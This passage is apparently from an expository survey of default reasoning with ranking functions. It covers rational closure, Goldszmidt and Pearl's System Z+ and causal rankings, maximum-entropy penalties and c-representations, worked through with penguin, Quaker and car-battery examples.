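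Their thesis is that any reasonable system should accept all the conclusions in the rational closure, and perhaps some more, as long as the result is still rational. They do not claim that rational closure is the right answer in every situation. Geffner's example seems to me a problem for their thesis, because the rational closure includes the conclusion that a penguin in class C does not fly. If that conclusion is unjustified, a reasonable system has to drop some of the closure's conclusions as well as add new ones.

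### What it costs to compute

Labelling n rules takes no more work than testing them for consistency, which requires on the order of n² *satisfiability tests* (checks of whether some world makes a formula true). In the worst case, each round removes only one rule, so the total is n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 52,975 for 325 rules. The five bird rules take seven tests, five in the first round and two in the second.

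Once the rules have labels, Goldszmidt and Pearl's method answers each question with on the order of log n tests. To find a proposition's rank, we test whether it is consistent with the rules in the upper half of the labels, then keep halving the remaining range. Even if each of 325 rules had its own label, nine tests would be enough to rank one proposition, and eighteen would be enough to answer a question, which compares two ranks.

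A single satisfiability test can be very slow when the formulas are complicated, but it is fast for *Horn* rules, which have at most one unnegated proposition when written with "or". All five bird rules are Horn. For example, "birds fly" becomes "it is not a bird or it flies".

Dennison and colleagues implemented rational closure in answer set programming, where the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver searches for one. Their program starts with all possible assignments of labels to rules, excludes those that violate the tolerance conditions, and has the solver find the lowest labels that remain. They compared it with InfOCF, an existing solver written in Python, on sets of 25 to 325 rules. With 325 rules, their program took about 0.011 seconds on a laptop and InfOCF took about 0.12 seconds. InfOCF failed with a recursion error on larger sets.

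Every question in these trials repeated a rule from the list, so the correct answer was always yes, and the timings may differ for new questions. The program also accepts only single propositions and their negations on either side of a rule. It can answer whether penguins fly, but users would have to extend it to ask about penguins that are birds, or about red birds.

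## System Z+: rules with stated strengths and causal rules

System Z determines which rules take precedence, but it doesn't let an author specify that one rule is more reliable than another. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1991) added this option in *System-Z+* by attaching a number to each rule.

People assert some rules more firmly than others. Someone shot with a loaded gun normally dies, and someone who is alive now is normally alive later. Both rules have exceptions, but Goldszmidt and Pearl observe that we state the first with more conviction. Our confidence in the second also depends on whether "later" means a second or a year. An engineer may be sure that multipliers fail more often than adders without knowing either failure rate.

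### Strengths, priorities and ranks

The *strength* of a rule is a whole number δ (the Greek letter delta), starting from 0. A ranking satisfies "if A, normally B" with strength δ when

κ(not B | A) > δ.

In terms of probability, this means

P(B | A) ≥ 1 − Cε^(δ+1),

where C is a positive constant. The exponent is δ + 1 because that is the lowest whole number above δ. If ε is 0.01 and C is 1, a rule of strength 0 allows one exception in a hundred, a rule of strength 1 allows one in ten thousand, and a rule of strength 2 allows one in a million. A rule without a stated strength has strength 0, so System Z is the special case in which every strength is 0.

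System Z+ again uses the ranking that gives every world its lowest possible rank. In place of System Z's labels, each rule r has a *priority* Z(r), and two equations connect priorities with ranks:

κ(w) = 0, if w falsifies no rule; otherwise κ(w) = 1 + the highest priority of any rule that w falsifies;

Z(r) = the lowest rank of any world that verifies r + the strength of r.

The ranks and priorities depend on each other, but we can solve the equations by taking the rules in the right order. If the whole set tolerates a rule, some world of rank 0 verifies it, so its priority equals its strength. Next, we look for rules that the remaining rules tolerate. The worlds that verify such a rule without falsifying any remaining rule can falsify only rules whose priorities we already know, so we can calculate their ranks and then a provisional priority for each rule. We make the lowest of these priorities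 final and repeat the calculation for the other rules.

Suppose "birds fly" has strength 0, "penguins are birds" 2, "penguins do not fly" 1, "birds have wings" 1 and "flying things are airborne" 0.

| Rule | Lowest-ranked world that verifies it | Rank of that world | Strength | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | ordinary flying bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying things are airborne | ordinary flying bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
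| Birds have wings | ordinary flying bird | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penguins do not fly | winged, flightless penguin that is a bird | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins are birds | winged, flightless penguin that is a bird | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The priorities then determine the ranks of the penguin worlds:

| The penguin is | Highest-priority rule it falsifies | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| a flightless bird with wings | "birds fly" (0) | 1 |
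| a flightless bird without wings | "birds have wings" (1) | 2 |
| a flying bird | "penguins do not fly" (2) | 3 |
| not a bird | "penguins are birds" (3) | 4 |

System Z gives the same rank to a penguin that flies and a penguin that is not a bird. With the stated strengths, System Z+ ranks the one that is not a bird as more surprising.

After the first round, the procedure sets the priority of only one rule at a time, because setting one rule's priority can make a lower priority possible for another. In a five-rule example from Goldszmidt and Pearl, one rule gets a priority of 36 if we set it too early, but only 3 if we wait. The lower priority comes from a world that falsifies another rule, so we have to find that rule's priority first.

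Goldszmidt and Pearl originally conjectured that finding the priorities would require an exponential search. They later proved in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 2013, dating from 1992) that on the order of n² log n satisfiability tests are enough for n rules, a factor of log n more than for System Z.

### What the strengths cannot change

No choice of strengths can make a consistent set of rules inconsistent. For example, the System Z ranking of the bird rules uses ranks 0, 1 and 2. Some world of rank 0 verifies each rule with label 0, and only worlds of rank 1 or higher falsify it. We can therefore satisfy any strengths for these rules by widening the gap between ranks 0 and 1, and any strengths for the rules with label 1 by widening the gap between ranks 1 and 2.

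With the strengths above, a gap of 2 followed by a gap of 3 is enough, so the new ranks are 0, 2 and 5. This shows that a suitable ranking exists, although it is not the lowest one. Conversely, any ranking that satisfies the rules with their strengths also satisfies them without the strengths. An author can therefore change the strengths without testing for consistency again.

Specificity doesn't depend on the strengths either. Suppose "birds fly" has strength 100 and both penguin rules have strength 0. A flightless penguin falsifies "birds fly", so its rank is at least 101, and "penguins do not fly" gets priority 101. A flying penguin has rank 102, so penguins still do not fly. Goldszmidt and Pearl prove in general that if the if-part of one rule p-entails the if-part of another, and no world verifies both rules, the rule about the narrower class has the higher priority.

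This works because strengths and priorities measure different things. The strength of "penguins do not fly" is how surprising flight would be *given* a penguin, whereas its priority also includes the surprise of meeting a penguin. Making "birds fly" firmer therefore also makes penguins more surprising. If "birds fly" has strength 100, a penguin has rank 101, so a lower strength is better for an author who expects to meet penguins.

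### Quakers, Republicans and classes that merely overlap

Strengths matter most when neither class is narrower than the other. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, and each rule tolerates the other, so their priorities equal their strengths. Suppose the Quaker rule has strength 2 and the Republican rule has strength 1. If Nixon, who is both, is a pacifist, he falsifies the Republican rule, and the world has rank 2. If he is not, he falsifies the Quaker rule, and the world has rank 3. We conclude that he is a pacifist because that world has the lower rank. Reversing the strengths reverses the conclusion, and equal strengths support neither conclusion, as in System Z.

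According to Goldszmidt and Pearl, the strengths here express whether whoever writes the rules thinks religious convictions carry more weight than political affiliations. But a rule's strength officially means how rare its exceptions are, and the rarity of exceptions in each class does not determine what happens where the classes overlap. Suppose ten of 10,000 Quakers are not pacifists, those ten are the only Quaker Republicans, and 10,000 of a million Republicans are pacifists. The Quaker rule has an error of 0.001 and the Republican rule an error of 0.01, yet no Quaker Republican is a pacifist. Comparing strengths gives an answer only if we also assume that every situation is as normal as the rules permit.

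Rules that support the same conclusion don't reinforce each other. Suppose there is a third rule, that members of peace societies are normally pacifists, and all three rules have strength 1. A Quaker Republican who belongs to a peace society falsifies one rule by being a pacifist and two by not being one, but both worlds have rank 2. Goldszmidt and Pearl add up support only in their "nothing else considered" updates, which handle evidence about individuals.

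Strengths also give an author some control over the earlier question of whether penguins fly if they belong to an unrelated class C whose members normally fly. With the strengths used above, a flying penguin in C has rank 3, and a flightless one has a rank equal to the strength of "Cs fly" plus 1. It follows that the penguin doesn't fly if that strength is below 2 and does fly if it is above 2, while a strength of exactly 2 leaves the question open. To choose among these answers, the author must first work out the priority of the penguin rule, which still depends on "birds fly".

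### Penguins get their wings back, at a price

In the table of penguin worlds, a winged penguin has rank 1 and a wingless one rank 2, so it follows that penguins have wings. System Z left this undecided because of the drowning problem. In System Z+, it follows whenever "birds have wings" is stronger than "birds fly". Goldszmidt and Pearl suggest that this fits an intuition that anatomy is more typical of a class than performance.

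Unfortunately, the same difference in strength prevents us from concluding that wingless birds fly. A wingless bird that flies falsifies only "birds have wings", while one that doesn't fly also falsifies "birds fly". Both have rank 2, because only the highest priority among the falsified rules counts. Making "birds fly" the stronger rule restores the conclusion, but then we can no longer conclude that penguins have wings.

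| Strength of "birds fly" | Strength of "birds have wings" | Do penguins have wings? | Do wingless birds fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | undecided |
| 0 | 0 | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | 0 | undecided | yes |

Few people would object to losing the conclusion that wingless birds fly, because we know that birds need wings to fly. But the rules don't contain that knowledge, and the conclusion is also lost for properties unrelated to flight. If "birds have wings" is replaced with "birds lay eggs" and the egg rule is stronger, it follows that penguins lay eggs, but nothing follows about whether birds that lay no eggs, including all males, can fly. Goldszmidt and Pearl themselves call the solution "not entirely satisfactory".

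In *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability* (2013, first published in 1994), Tan agrees with Boutilier that the rules require too little, and adds a condition on pairs of worlds. Suppose one world verifies some rules that a second world falsifies, and every other rule has the same status in both. Then the second world must rank higher, by more than the greatest strength among the rules on which they differ.

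A flightless penguin with wings and a flightless penguin without them differ only in whether they satisfy the rule that birds have wings, so the wingless one must rank higher even if all the strengths are 0. The condition also ranks a wingless bird that can't fly above a wingless bird that can. The lowest ranking that meets all these conditions implies that penguins have wings and that wingless birds fly. Tan proves that the extra conditions never make a consistent set of rules inconsistent, but gives no procedure for computing the ranking from the rules.

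### Two sets of rules with the same ranks

Suppose Mia accepts only the rule "birds fly", and Leo accepts only the rule "what does not fly is not a bird". A flightless bird falsifies either rule, and nothing else does. In both cases System Z gives flightless birds rank 1 and everything else rank 0, so Mia and Leo answer every question and respond to every observation in the same way.

Now both hear a new rule, "birds do not fly". It contradicts Mia's rule, since no ranking can satisfy both. Leo can accept it. His old rule keeps label 0 and the new one gets label 1, which gives these ranks:

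| World | Before, for both | After, for Leo |
|---|---|---|
| flying, not a bird | 0 | 0 |
| flightless, not a bird | 0 | 0 |
| flightless bird | 1 | 1 |
| flying bird | 0 | 2 |

Leo now believes that birds are rare and flying birds are even rarer. This would be correct on an island with a thousand tortoises and ten kiwis, where no bird flies and nearly everything that doesn't fly is not a bird.

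Goldszmidt and Pearl conclude that a set of rules represents a person's state of belief better than a ranking does. The ranking for Mia also satisfies "what does not fly is not a bird", but she never asserted that rule, so it gives her no reason to resist new information. They use the same idea to interpret sentences with one "if" inside another, such as "If you wear a helmet whenever you ride a motorcycle, you won't get hurt badly if you fall off." To evaluate this sentence, we add the rule "if you ride, you wear a helmet" and check whether the enlarged set implies that you won't get hurt badly if you fall off.

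A defender of Spohn's view could reply that rankings can also be updated with new rules. Updating the original ranking on "it is not a flying bird" with firmness 2 gives exactly Leo's new ranks. But the update is the same for Mia and Leo, so it does not show that Mia has to withdraw something she asserted. So a ranking is enough for answering questions and learning from observations, but accepting or rejecting general claims requires a record of the rules. Rules are also much more compact than a ranking, since 20 basic propositions give more than a million worlds to rank.

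### Rules from causes to effects

Some rules lead from a cause to its effect, as in "if the bottle leaks, the grass gets wet". Others lead from an effect to its cause, as in "if the grass is wet, it has rained". Chaining these two rules would let us infer from a leaking bottle that it has rained.

In 1987 Pearl argued that logics for rules with exceptions draw wrong conclusions because they treat rules from cause to effect and rules from effect to cause alike. Suppose a child who can read is normally over seven. If Joe recites Shakespeare, we infer that he can read, and so that he is probably over seven. If we hear instead that Joe's father is a professor of English, we may again infer that Joe can read, but we learn nothing about his age. The two arguments have the same form, but reciting is evidence that Joe can read, while his father's profession helps to explain why he can.

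Pearl proposed labelling each rule as causal or evidential. If a causal rule is our only reason to believe that Joe can read, we may not apply an evidential rule to that belief. This blocks the bad inference, but Pearl conceded that labels alone can't capture how well a cause explains its effect. If a car won't start and has no spark plugs, we don't need a dead battery to explain the failure. Old spark plugs are a weaker explanation, so they should not rule out a dead battery.

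Goldszmidt and Pearl later took a different approach, in which rules lead only from causes to effects. Reasoning from effects back to causes must then come from the ranking, but the lowest admissible ranking is unsuitable for this.

### The ignition key and the battery

The trouble appears with two rules about a car:

- if you turn the ignition key, the car starts;
- if you turn the key and the battery is dead, the car does not start.

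System Z gives the two rules labels 0 and 1. If you turn the key, the least surprising world is one in which the battery is good and the car starts, so we conclude that the battery is good. If you don't turn the key, neither rule applies, so a dead battery and a good one both have rank 0 and we conclude nothing about the battery. Turning the key thus seems to be evidence that the battery is good, as though turning it affected the battery.

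It is reasonable to conclude that the battery is good when you turn the key. This follows by p-entailment, just as "birds are normally not penguins" follows from the bird rules. If turning the key normally starts the car and a dead battery prevents this, then the battery is normally good when the key is turned. The problem is that the conclusion disappears when nobody turns the key, although the rules give no reason to think that the key affects the battery.

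### The Markov condition for ranks

To remove this spurious connection, Goldszmidt and Pearl represent causal rules as a network. They draw an arrow from each proposition in the if-part of a rule to the proposition in its then-part, and require that no path of arrows leads back to where it started. The *direct causes* of a proposition are those with arrows pointing to it. The *Markov condition* requires that, once we know the direct causes of an event, learning about anything other than its effects makes no difference to how surprising the event is. For ranks, this amounts to

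κ(w) = the sum, over all basic propositions, of the rank of the proposition's value in w given the values of its direct causes in w.

Goldszmidt and Pearl call rankings of this form *stratified*. They are the counterpart of *Bayesian networks*, which calculate the probability of a world by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its parts. For the car, the formula becomes

κ(w) = κ(key) + κ(battery) + κ(start | key, battery).

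System Z's ranking violates this condition. Turning the key and a dead battery each have rank 0, but together they have rank 1.

Under the Markov condition, a dead battery cannot have rank 0. If it did, turning the key with a dead battery would be no more surprising than turning the key. The car would then not start, so failing to start would be no more surprising than turning the key either, which contradicts the rule that turning the key starts the car. A dead battery must therefore have a rank of at least 1, and since the battery does not depend on the key, it has this rank whether or not anyone turns the key. The lowest stratified ranking differs from System Z's only in the last row:

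| Key turned | Battery | Car starts | System Z | Causal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | good | yes | 0 | 0 |
| yes | good | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | dead | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | dead | yes | 2 | 2 |
| no | good | yes or no | 0 | 0 |
| no | dead | yes or no | 0 | 1 |

Goldszmidt and Pearl motivate the condition by saying that thinking about possible future events should not change our beliefs about the past and present. The repaired example doesn't fully meet this standard. Before we had any rules about starting the car, we had no opinion about the battery, and now we believe that it is good, even though the rules leave the battery independent of the key. We can avoid this by including from the outset a rule that batteries are normally good. Goldszmidt and Pearl show that, with this extra rule, we can build the ranking one proposition at a time, from causes to effects.

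The condition also accounts for the wet grass. Let rain have rank 1 and a leaking bottle rank 2, independently. Suppose either makes wet grass unsurprising, and wet grass without either has rank 3. If we find the grass wet, rain is the least surprising explanation, so we believe that it rained. If we then learn that the bottle leaks, the world without rain has rank 2 and the world with rain has rank 3, so we now believe that it did not rain, and neither conclusion requires an evidential rule.

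### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested existing logics on a sequence of events now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Loaded guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive, but being shot with a loaded gun kills. We expect Fred to die. The logics also allowed an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each outcome involves one exception to the rules that things normally stay as they are. Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem did not depend on which of the logics they used or on how they represented time.

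Goldszmidt and Pearl point out that the problem has the same form as the car example with an added rule about leaving the headlights on.

| Car | Gun |
|---|---|
| If the headlights stay on for twelve hours, the battery is dead. | If the gun is loaded before the wait, it is loaded when fired. |
| If you turn the key, the car starts. | If Fred is alive before the shot, he is alive after it. |
| If you turn the key and the battery is dead, the car does not start. | If Fred is alive before the shot and the gun is loaded when fired, he is dead after it. |

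Suppose the headlights were on all night and we turn the key. In System Z, the headlight rule and the key rule both have label 0. A world where the battery is dead and the car does not start is an exception to the key rule, while a world where the battery has survived and the car starts is an exception to the headlight rule. Both worlds have rank 1, so System Z does not determine whether the car starts.

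Strengths could break the tie, but only if we asserted the rule that loaded guns stay loaded more firmly than the rule that living people stay alive. This would be the wrong reason to expect Fred to die, because we can expect his death without believing that the first rule is firmer.

The Markov condition gives the right answer without any such comparison. Given that the headlights were on, a dead battery adds no surprise and a good battery adds at least 1, whether or not the key is turned. Given a dead battery and a turned key, the car's failure to start adds no surprise. So the car does not start and, by the same reasoning, Fred dies. An exception to the key rule no longer makes a world more surprising when the battery explains it.

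Goldszmidt and Pearl call a conclusion *c-entailed* if it holds in every stratified ranking that satisfies the rules. C-entailment is more cautious than some other solutions to the Yale problem. Suppose a gun is known to be loaded at noon and not loaded at one o'clock, and the only rules are that a gun loaded in one minute is normally still loaded in the next. *Chronological minimization*, which postpones exceptions as long as possible, implies that the gun stayed loaded until the last minute. C-entailment implies only that the gun became unloaded at some point, which is all the evidence supports.

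### Observing and intervening

If we find the battery dead, we suspect that someone left the headlights on. If we drain the battery ourselves, we have no reason to suspect this. The conditional ranks used so far deal only with observation, but the network lets us calculate the effect of an action too. Goldszmidt and Pearl treat an action as an intervention that overrides the normal causes of one proposition and leaves every other causal connection intact. If the action makes x true, the new rank of each world in which x is true is

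κ(w) − κ(x | the direct causes of x in w),

and the action rules out every other world. The subtraction removes whatever surprise x contributed, because x no longer needs an explanation.

Suppose that leaving the headlights on has rank 1. If the lights are on, a dead battery adds nothing to the rank and a good battery adds 1. If the lights are off, a dead battery adds 2.

| Headlights | Battery | At first | We find the battery dead | We drain the battery |
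|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | good | 0 | ruled out | ruled out |
| off | dead | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| on | dead | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on | good | 2 | ruled out | ruled out |

Finding the battery dead makes us believe that the headlights were on, but draining it ourselves leaves our belief that they were off as firm as before. If a proposition has no causes in the network, as with turning the key, acting and observing have the same effect on the ranks.

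In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013, first published in 1993), Pearl uses this account of actions to interpret advice such as "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". He ranks worlds by how good or bad they are as well as by how surprising they are. Rain without an umbrella has value −1, meaning "very undesirable", and everything else has value 0. On a cloudy day rain has surprise rank 0, so taking an umbrella removes the risk of a very undesirable outcome. On a clear day rain has surprise rank 1. One degree of surprise cancels one degree of badness, so the advice no longer applies.

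### Where the causal reading gives out

Some sets of rules are consistent but have no causal reading. An example is the two rules about the ignition key together with two more, that turning the key causes a power surge and that the surge kills the battery. An admissible ranking exists for these four rules, but no stratified ranking satisfies them. If turning the key normally starts the car, the battery must normally be good when we turn the key, but the two rules about the surge imply that the battery is normally dead. It seems right to reject these rules as a description of how one car works.

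Another difficulty is that a set of causal rules may have several minimal rankings. The rules about Quakers and Republicans are an example if we treat each affiliation as a cause of someone's views on war. Under the Markov condition the two affiliations are independent, so if neither were surprising, a Quaker Republican would not be surprising either. But whatever that person thought about war would then be an unsurprising exception to one of the rules, so at least one affiliation must be surprising. In one minimal ranking Quakers are surprising and Nixon is a pacifist, and in the other Republicans are surprising and he is not. The rules don't favor either ranking, so the causal reading leaves Nixon's pacifism undecided.

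Causal rankings can also replace ordinary probabilities that are not extreme. In the 1994 paper *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013) tried this on a network for diagnosing cars that will not start. They chose a value for ε and gave each probability p the rank k for which ε^(k+1) < p ≤ ε^k. They then compared the orderings of six possible faults by rank and by probability under eight combinations of evidence.

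With ε = 0.2, the two orderings agreed in all eight cases, apart from ties between ranks. With ε = 0.02, the two most likely faults changed places in three cases. In theory, ranks and probabilities agree as ε approaches zero, but a small ε discards more information when the probabilities are moderate. With ε = 0.02, every probability above 0.02 has rank 0, so an event with probability 0.03 counts as no more surprising than its opposite.

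The order of the faults was easier to reproduce than the firmness of belief in a fault. In one case, the fuel gauge showed fuel, the lights worked, and the engine turned over but did not start. At ε = 0.02, the ranks implied that the fuel pump was faulty. When Darwiche and Goldszmidt instead calculated the probability of that fault and converted only the result into a rank, it was undecided whether the pump was faulty.

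## Maximum entropy and c-representations: adding up penalties for broken rules

System Z and System Z+ rank a world only by its most serious rule violation, which is why System Z ranks a wingless penguin as no more surprising than a winged one. An obvious repair is to give each rule a penalty and rank a world by the total penalty of the rules it falsifies, but this requires a way to choose the penalties. *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, 1990) derives them from maximum entropy, a general principle for picking one probability distribution when the available information fits many.

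### Spreading the exceptions

Suppose that nine in ten Swedes are blond and nine in ten are well-mannered. These figures leave open how often the two kinds of exception coincide. Here are three distributions that fit them:

| | Exceptions always coincide | Exceptions never coincide | Exceptions are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| blond and well-mannered | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| blond and ill-mannered | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
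| not blond, well-mannered | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| not blond, ill-mannered | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| entropy | 0.325 | 0.639 | 0.650 |

The *entropy* of a distribution is

H = −Σ P(w) log P(w),

summed over all worlds w (with natural logarithms here, and with worlds of probability zero contributing nothing). It measures how uncertain the distribution leaves us. For the throw of a die, it is highest when all six faces are equally likely and zero when one face is certain. The *principle of maximum entropy* tells us to choose, among all the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, the one with the highest entropy. For the Swedes this is the last column, where hair colour and manners have nothing to do with each other.

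Counting gives the same answer. If one of ten Swedes is not blond and one is ill-mannered, there are 100 ways to assign these two exceptions, and both fall on the same person in only ten of them. If all 100 are equally likely, the Swede who is not blond has a 90 per cent chance of being well-mannered, as in the last column. Bacchus et al. (1993), in *Statistical Foundations for Default Reasoning*, start from this kind of counting. They read rules as extreme statistics, treat all worlds that fit those statistics as equally likely, and show that the 1990 approach can be embedded in their framework.

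Bourne (1999), in *Default reasoning using maximum entropy and variable strength defaults*, argues that the maximum entropy distribution is the least biased choice, and that any other choice relies on information the rules do not contain. This is a good argument if the rules contain everything we know, but often they don't. Someone who writes that the hall lamp and the kitchen lamp each normally work may also know that both are on one fuse, in which case their failures are not independent.

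### From factors to penalties

To apply the principle to rules, we replace the error of 0.1 with ε and let ε shrink. The standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints introduces one unknown number λ, a *Lagrange multiplier*, for each constraint. If every rule has an error of exactly ε, the solution has the form

log P(w) = constant + (sum of λ over the rules w falsifies) − ε/(1 − ε) × (sum of λ over the rules w verifies).

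The logarithm is a sum with one term per rule, so the probability is a product with one factor per rule. As ε approaches zero, the factors for verified rules approach 1, and only the factors for falsified rules matter. Goldszmidt and colleagues look for a solution in which each of these factors shrinks like a power of ε. The exponent is the rule's *penalty*. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, so

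κ(w) = the sum of the penalties of the rules that w falsifies.

The penalties must also give each rule the right error. Exceptions to a rule should be about ε times as probable as the cases that verify it, which means that

the lowest rank of any world that falsifies the rule = 1 + the lowest rank of any world that verifies it.

This gives one equation and one unknown penalty for each rule. For the two rules about Swedes, both penalties are 1, so a Swede who is neither blond nor well-mannered has rank 2. This matches the probability of ε² in the independent distribution.

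In general the equations are awkward to solve, because the penalties appear inside the minima on both sides. Goldszmidt and colleagues give a procedure for sets in which, for every rule, some world falsifies that rule and no other. The left side of each equation is then just the rule's own penalty. The procedure assigns a penalty of 1 to every rule that the whole set tolerates, then repeatedly settles the lowest remaining penalty.

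### The bird rules solved

Each of the five bird rules can be broken without breaking the others. The whole set tolerates "birds fly", "birds have wings" and "flying things are airborne", so these three rules have a penalty of 1.

Let x be the penalty of "penguins are birds" and y the penalty of "penguins do not fly". A penguin that is a bird must break either "birds fly", at a cost of 1, or "penguins do not fly", at a cost of y. A penguin that does not fly must break either "birds fly" or "penguins are birds". Hence

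x = 1 + min(1, y)
y = 1 + min(1, x).

Neither x nor y can be below 1, so both minima are 1 and both penalties are 2. In the resulting ranks for penguins, all the flying ones are airborne:

| The penguin is | Rules it falsifies | System Z | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| a flightless bird with wings | "birds fly" | 1 | 1 |
| a flightless bird without wings | "birds fly", "birds have wings" | 1 | 2 |
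| a flying bird with wings | "penguins do not fly" | 2 | 2 |
| a flying bird without wings | "penguins do not fly", "birds have wings" | 2 | 3 |
| flightless and not a bird | "penguins are birds" | 2 | 2 |
| flying and not a bird | both penguin rules | 2 | 4 |

It now follows that penguins have wings, since the best winged penguin has rank 1 and the best wingless one has rank 2. This removes the drowning problem for penguins. It also follows that wingless birds fly, because a wingless bird has rank 1 if it flies and 2 if it does not. In System Z+, a choice of strengths could give either of these conclusions, but not both.

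Rules that support the same conclusion now reinforce each other. A Quaker Republican who belongs to a peace society breaks one rule by being a pacifist and two by not being one, so we expect this person to be a pacifist. This reinforcement is right only if the two supporting rules reflect separate influences. If most people join the peace society because they are Quakers, we have counted one reason twice.

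Penalties for broken rules can also add up until we give up a rule with a higher penalty instead. A penguin that neither flies nor has wings has rank 2 whether or not it is a bird, so we can't conclude either way. If we add "birds have beaks", a penguin that also lacks a beak has rank 3 if it is a bird and rank 2 if it isn't, so we conclude that it is not a bird. Bourne considers this more reasonable than insisting that something with no bird features is a bird. The conclusion is absurd for actual penguins, but only because "penguins are birds" has no exceptions and we have written it as a rule that allows them.

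The system also gives a better answer about a penguin that belongs to an unrelated class C, whose members normally fly. "Cs fly" has a penalty of 1. If the penguin flies, it breaks the penguin rule, for a penalty of 2. If it does not, it breaks "birds fly" and "Cs fly", for a total penalty of 2. The tie leaves the question open, whereas System Z concluded that the penguin does not fly. If we delete "birds fly", the penalty of the penguin rule drops to 1 and the tie remains, so a rule about a third class no longer determines the answer. Goldszmidt and colleagues say that their system can be viewed as an extension of rational closure, but in this example it also drops one of rational closure's conclusions, which seems to me an advantage.

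### One rule or two

Suppose we replace the two rules about Swedes with one, "Swedes are blond and well-mannered". We can derive each version from the other in System P, so p-entailment and System Z give the same answers for both, but maximum entropy does not. With two rules, it follows under maximum entropy that a Swede who is not blond is well-mannered. The single rule limits the exceptions to a total probability of ε, and the distribution with the highest entropy divides this equally among the three kinds of exception. All three then have rank 1, so nothing follows about the manners of a Swede who is not blond.

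Goldszmidt and colleagues admit that this sensitivity conflicts with a basic convention of logic. They suggest that it could be useful, since an author could write two rules for properties that vary independently and one rule for properties that go together. That works if every author knows to write rules this way, but it is risky when several people have compiled the list or someone has tidied it up.

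Listing all three rules removes the conclusion about the manners of Swedes who are not blond, even though the combined rule already follows from the other two and so should change nothing. The two separate rules allow nearly 2ε of all Swedes to be exceptions of one kind or another, but the combined rule allows only ε, so it is the one that limits the distribution.

Goldszmidt and colleagues think the main weakness of their approach is that it does not respond to causal information. For the two rules about the ignition key and the battery, adding penalties gives the same ranks as System Z, so turning the key is again evidence that the battery is good. In the Yale shooting problem, the gun becoming unloaded and Fred dying each carry a penalty of 1, so the approach does not settle whether Fred dies.

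### Rules of varying strength

Bourne and Parsons (2001), in *Extending the Maximum Entropy Approach to Variable Strength Defaults*, let each rule have its own strength s, which means that its error shrinks like ε to the power s. They leave the constant in front of this power open. The equation for each rule stays the same except that s replaces the 1. (A strength of 1 here corresponds to 0 in System Z+.)

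If f, w, b and n are the strengths of four of the bird rules, the penalties are as follows:

| Rule | Strength | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | f | f |
| Birds have wings | w | w |
| Penguins are birds | b | f + b |
| Penguins do not fly | n | f + n |

A winged penguin has rank f. A wingless one has rank f + w if it is a bird and f + b if it is not, and both are higher than f. Penguins therefore have wings whatever strengths we choose. In the class C question, if "Cs fly" has strength c, a flying penguin in C has rank f + n and a flightless one has rank f + c. The strength of "birds fly" cancels out, so the stronger of the two conflicting rules prevails. In System Z+, the answer also depended on the strength of "birds fly".

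Bourne and Parsons use strengths to explain a dispute over another standard example. Chaplains are men, marines are men, men drink beer, and chaplains do not. Whatever their strengths, these four rules imply that a marine who is a chaplain does not drink beer, because the only reason to expect a marine to drink is that marines are men, and chaplains are exceptional men in this respect. But marines might drink more than other men. Suppose the four rules each have strength 2 and we add "marines drink beer", which already follows from them with strength 2. If the new rule has strength 3, marine chaplains still do not drink. At strength 4 neither conclusion follows, and from strength 5 upwards they drink. Bourne and Parsons suggest that researchers disagreed about such examples because the conclusion depends on strengths that nobody had stated.

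### When the penalties are not unique

An example of Bourne's shows a drawback of leaving the constants open. Its three rules have the same form as "Swedes are blond", "Swedes are well-mannered" and "blond Swedes are well-mannered". The first two p-entail the third, and the first and third p-entail the second.

In an imagined population of 10,000 Swedes, 100 are not blond, and 99 of the 9,900 blond ones are ill-mannered. If one of the 100 who are not blond is ill-mannered, then 1 per cent of all the Swedes are. If 50 of them are, the figure is 1.49 per cent, and if all 100 are, it is 1.99 per cent. These figures have the same order of magnitude, so the rules have the same strengths in all three cases. But Swedes who are not blond are normally well-mannered in the first case and normally ill-mannered in the third, and in the second we cannot say. Bourne finds three rankings for the three rules,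 one for each case.

The third ranking requires a penalty of −1 for "Swedes are well-mannered", so breaking that rule makes a world *less* surprising. Bourne and Parsons treat a negative penalty as a sign that a rule is redundant and should be removed. Two rankings still remain, and they think only whoever wrote the rules can choose between them, by dropping one of the redundant rules or making it stronger.

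They also give a condition that guarantees a single solution. A ranking is *robust* if no two rules share a lowest-ranked falsifying world. If the penalties that solve the equations produce a robust ranking, they are the only solution. The ranking for the bird rules is robust, since each rule has lowest-ranked exceptions that break no other rule. The ranking for the Swede rules is not, because a blond, ill-mannered Swede is a lowest-ranked exception to two of them.

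A unique solution of the equations might not be the maximum entropy ranking, because the derivation assumes that every rule actually limits the distribution. Bourne and Parsons conjecture, but do not prove, that the two coincide when all the penalties are positive. As a practical check, they remove each rule in turn and see whether the others imply it with at least its stated strength. If no rule is redundant, the ranking is unique. All this takes much more computation than System Z does.

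### Any penalties that satisfy the rules

Gabriele Kern-Isberner, a computer scientist in Dortmund, kept the sum of penalties but dropped the requirement of maximum entropy. A *c-representation* of a set of rules is a ranking that satisfies all the rules and in which each world's rank is the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. The penalties, which Kern-Isberner calls *impact factors*, can otherwise be any whole numbers from 0 upwards.

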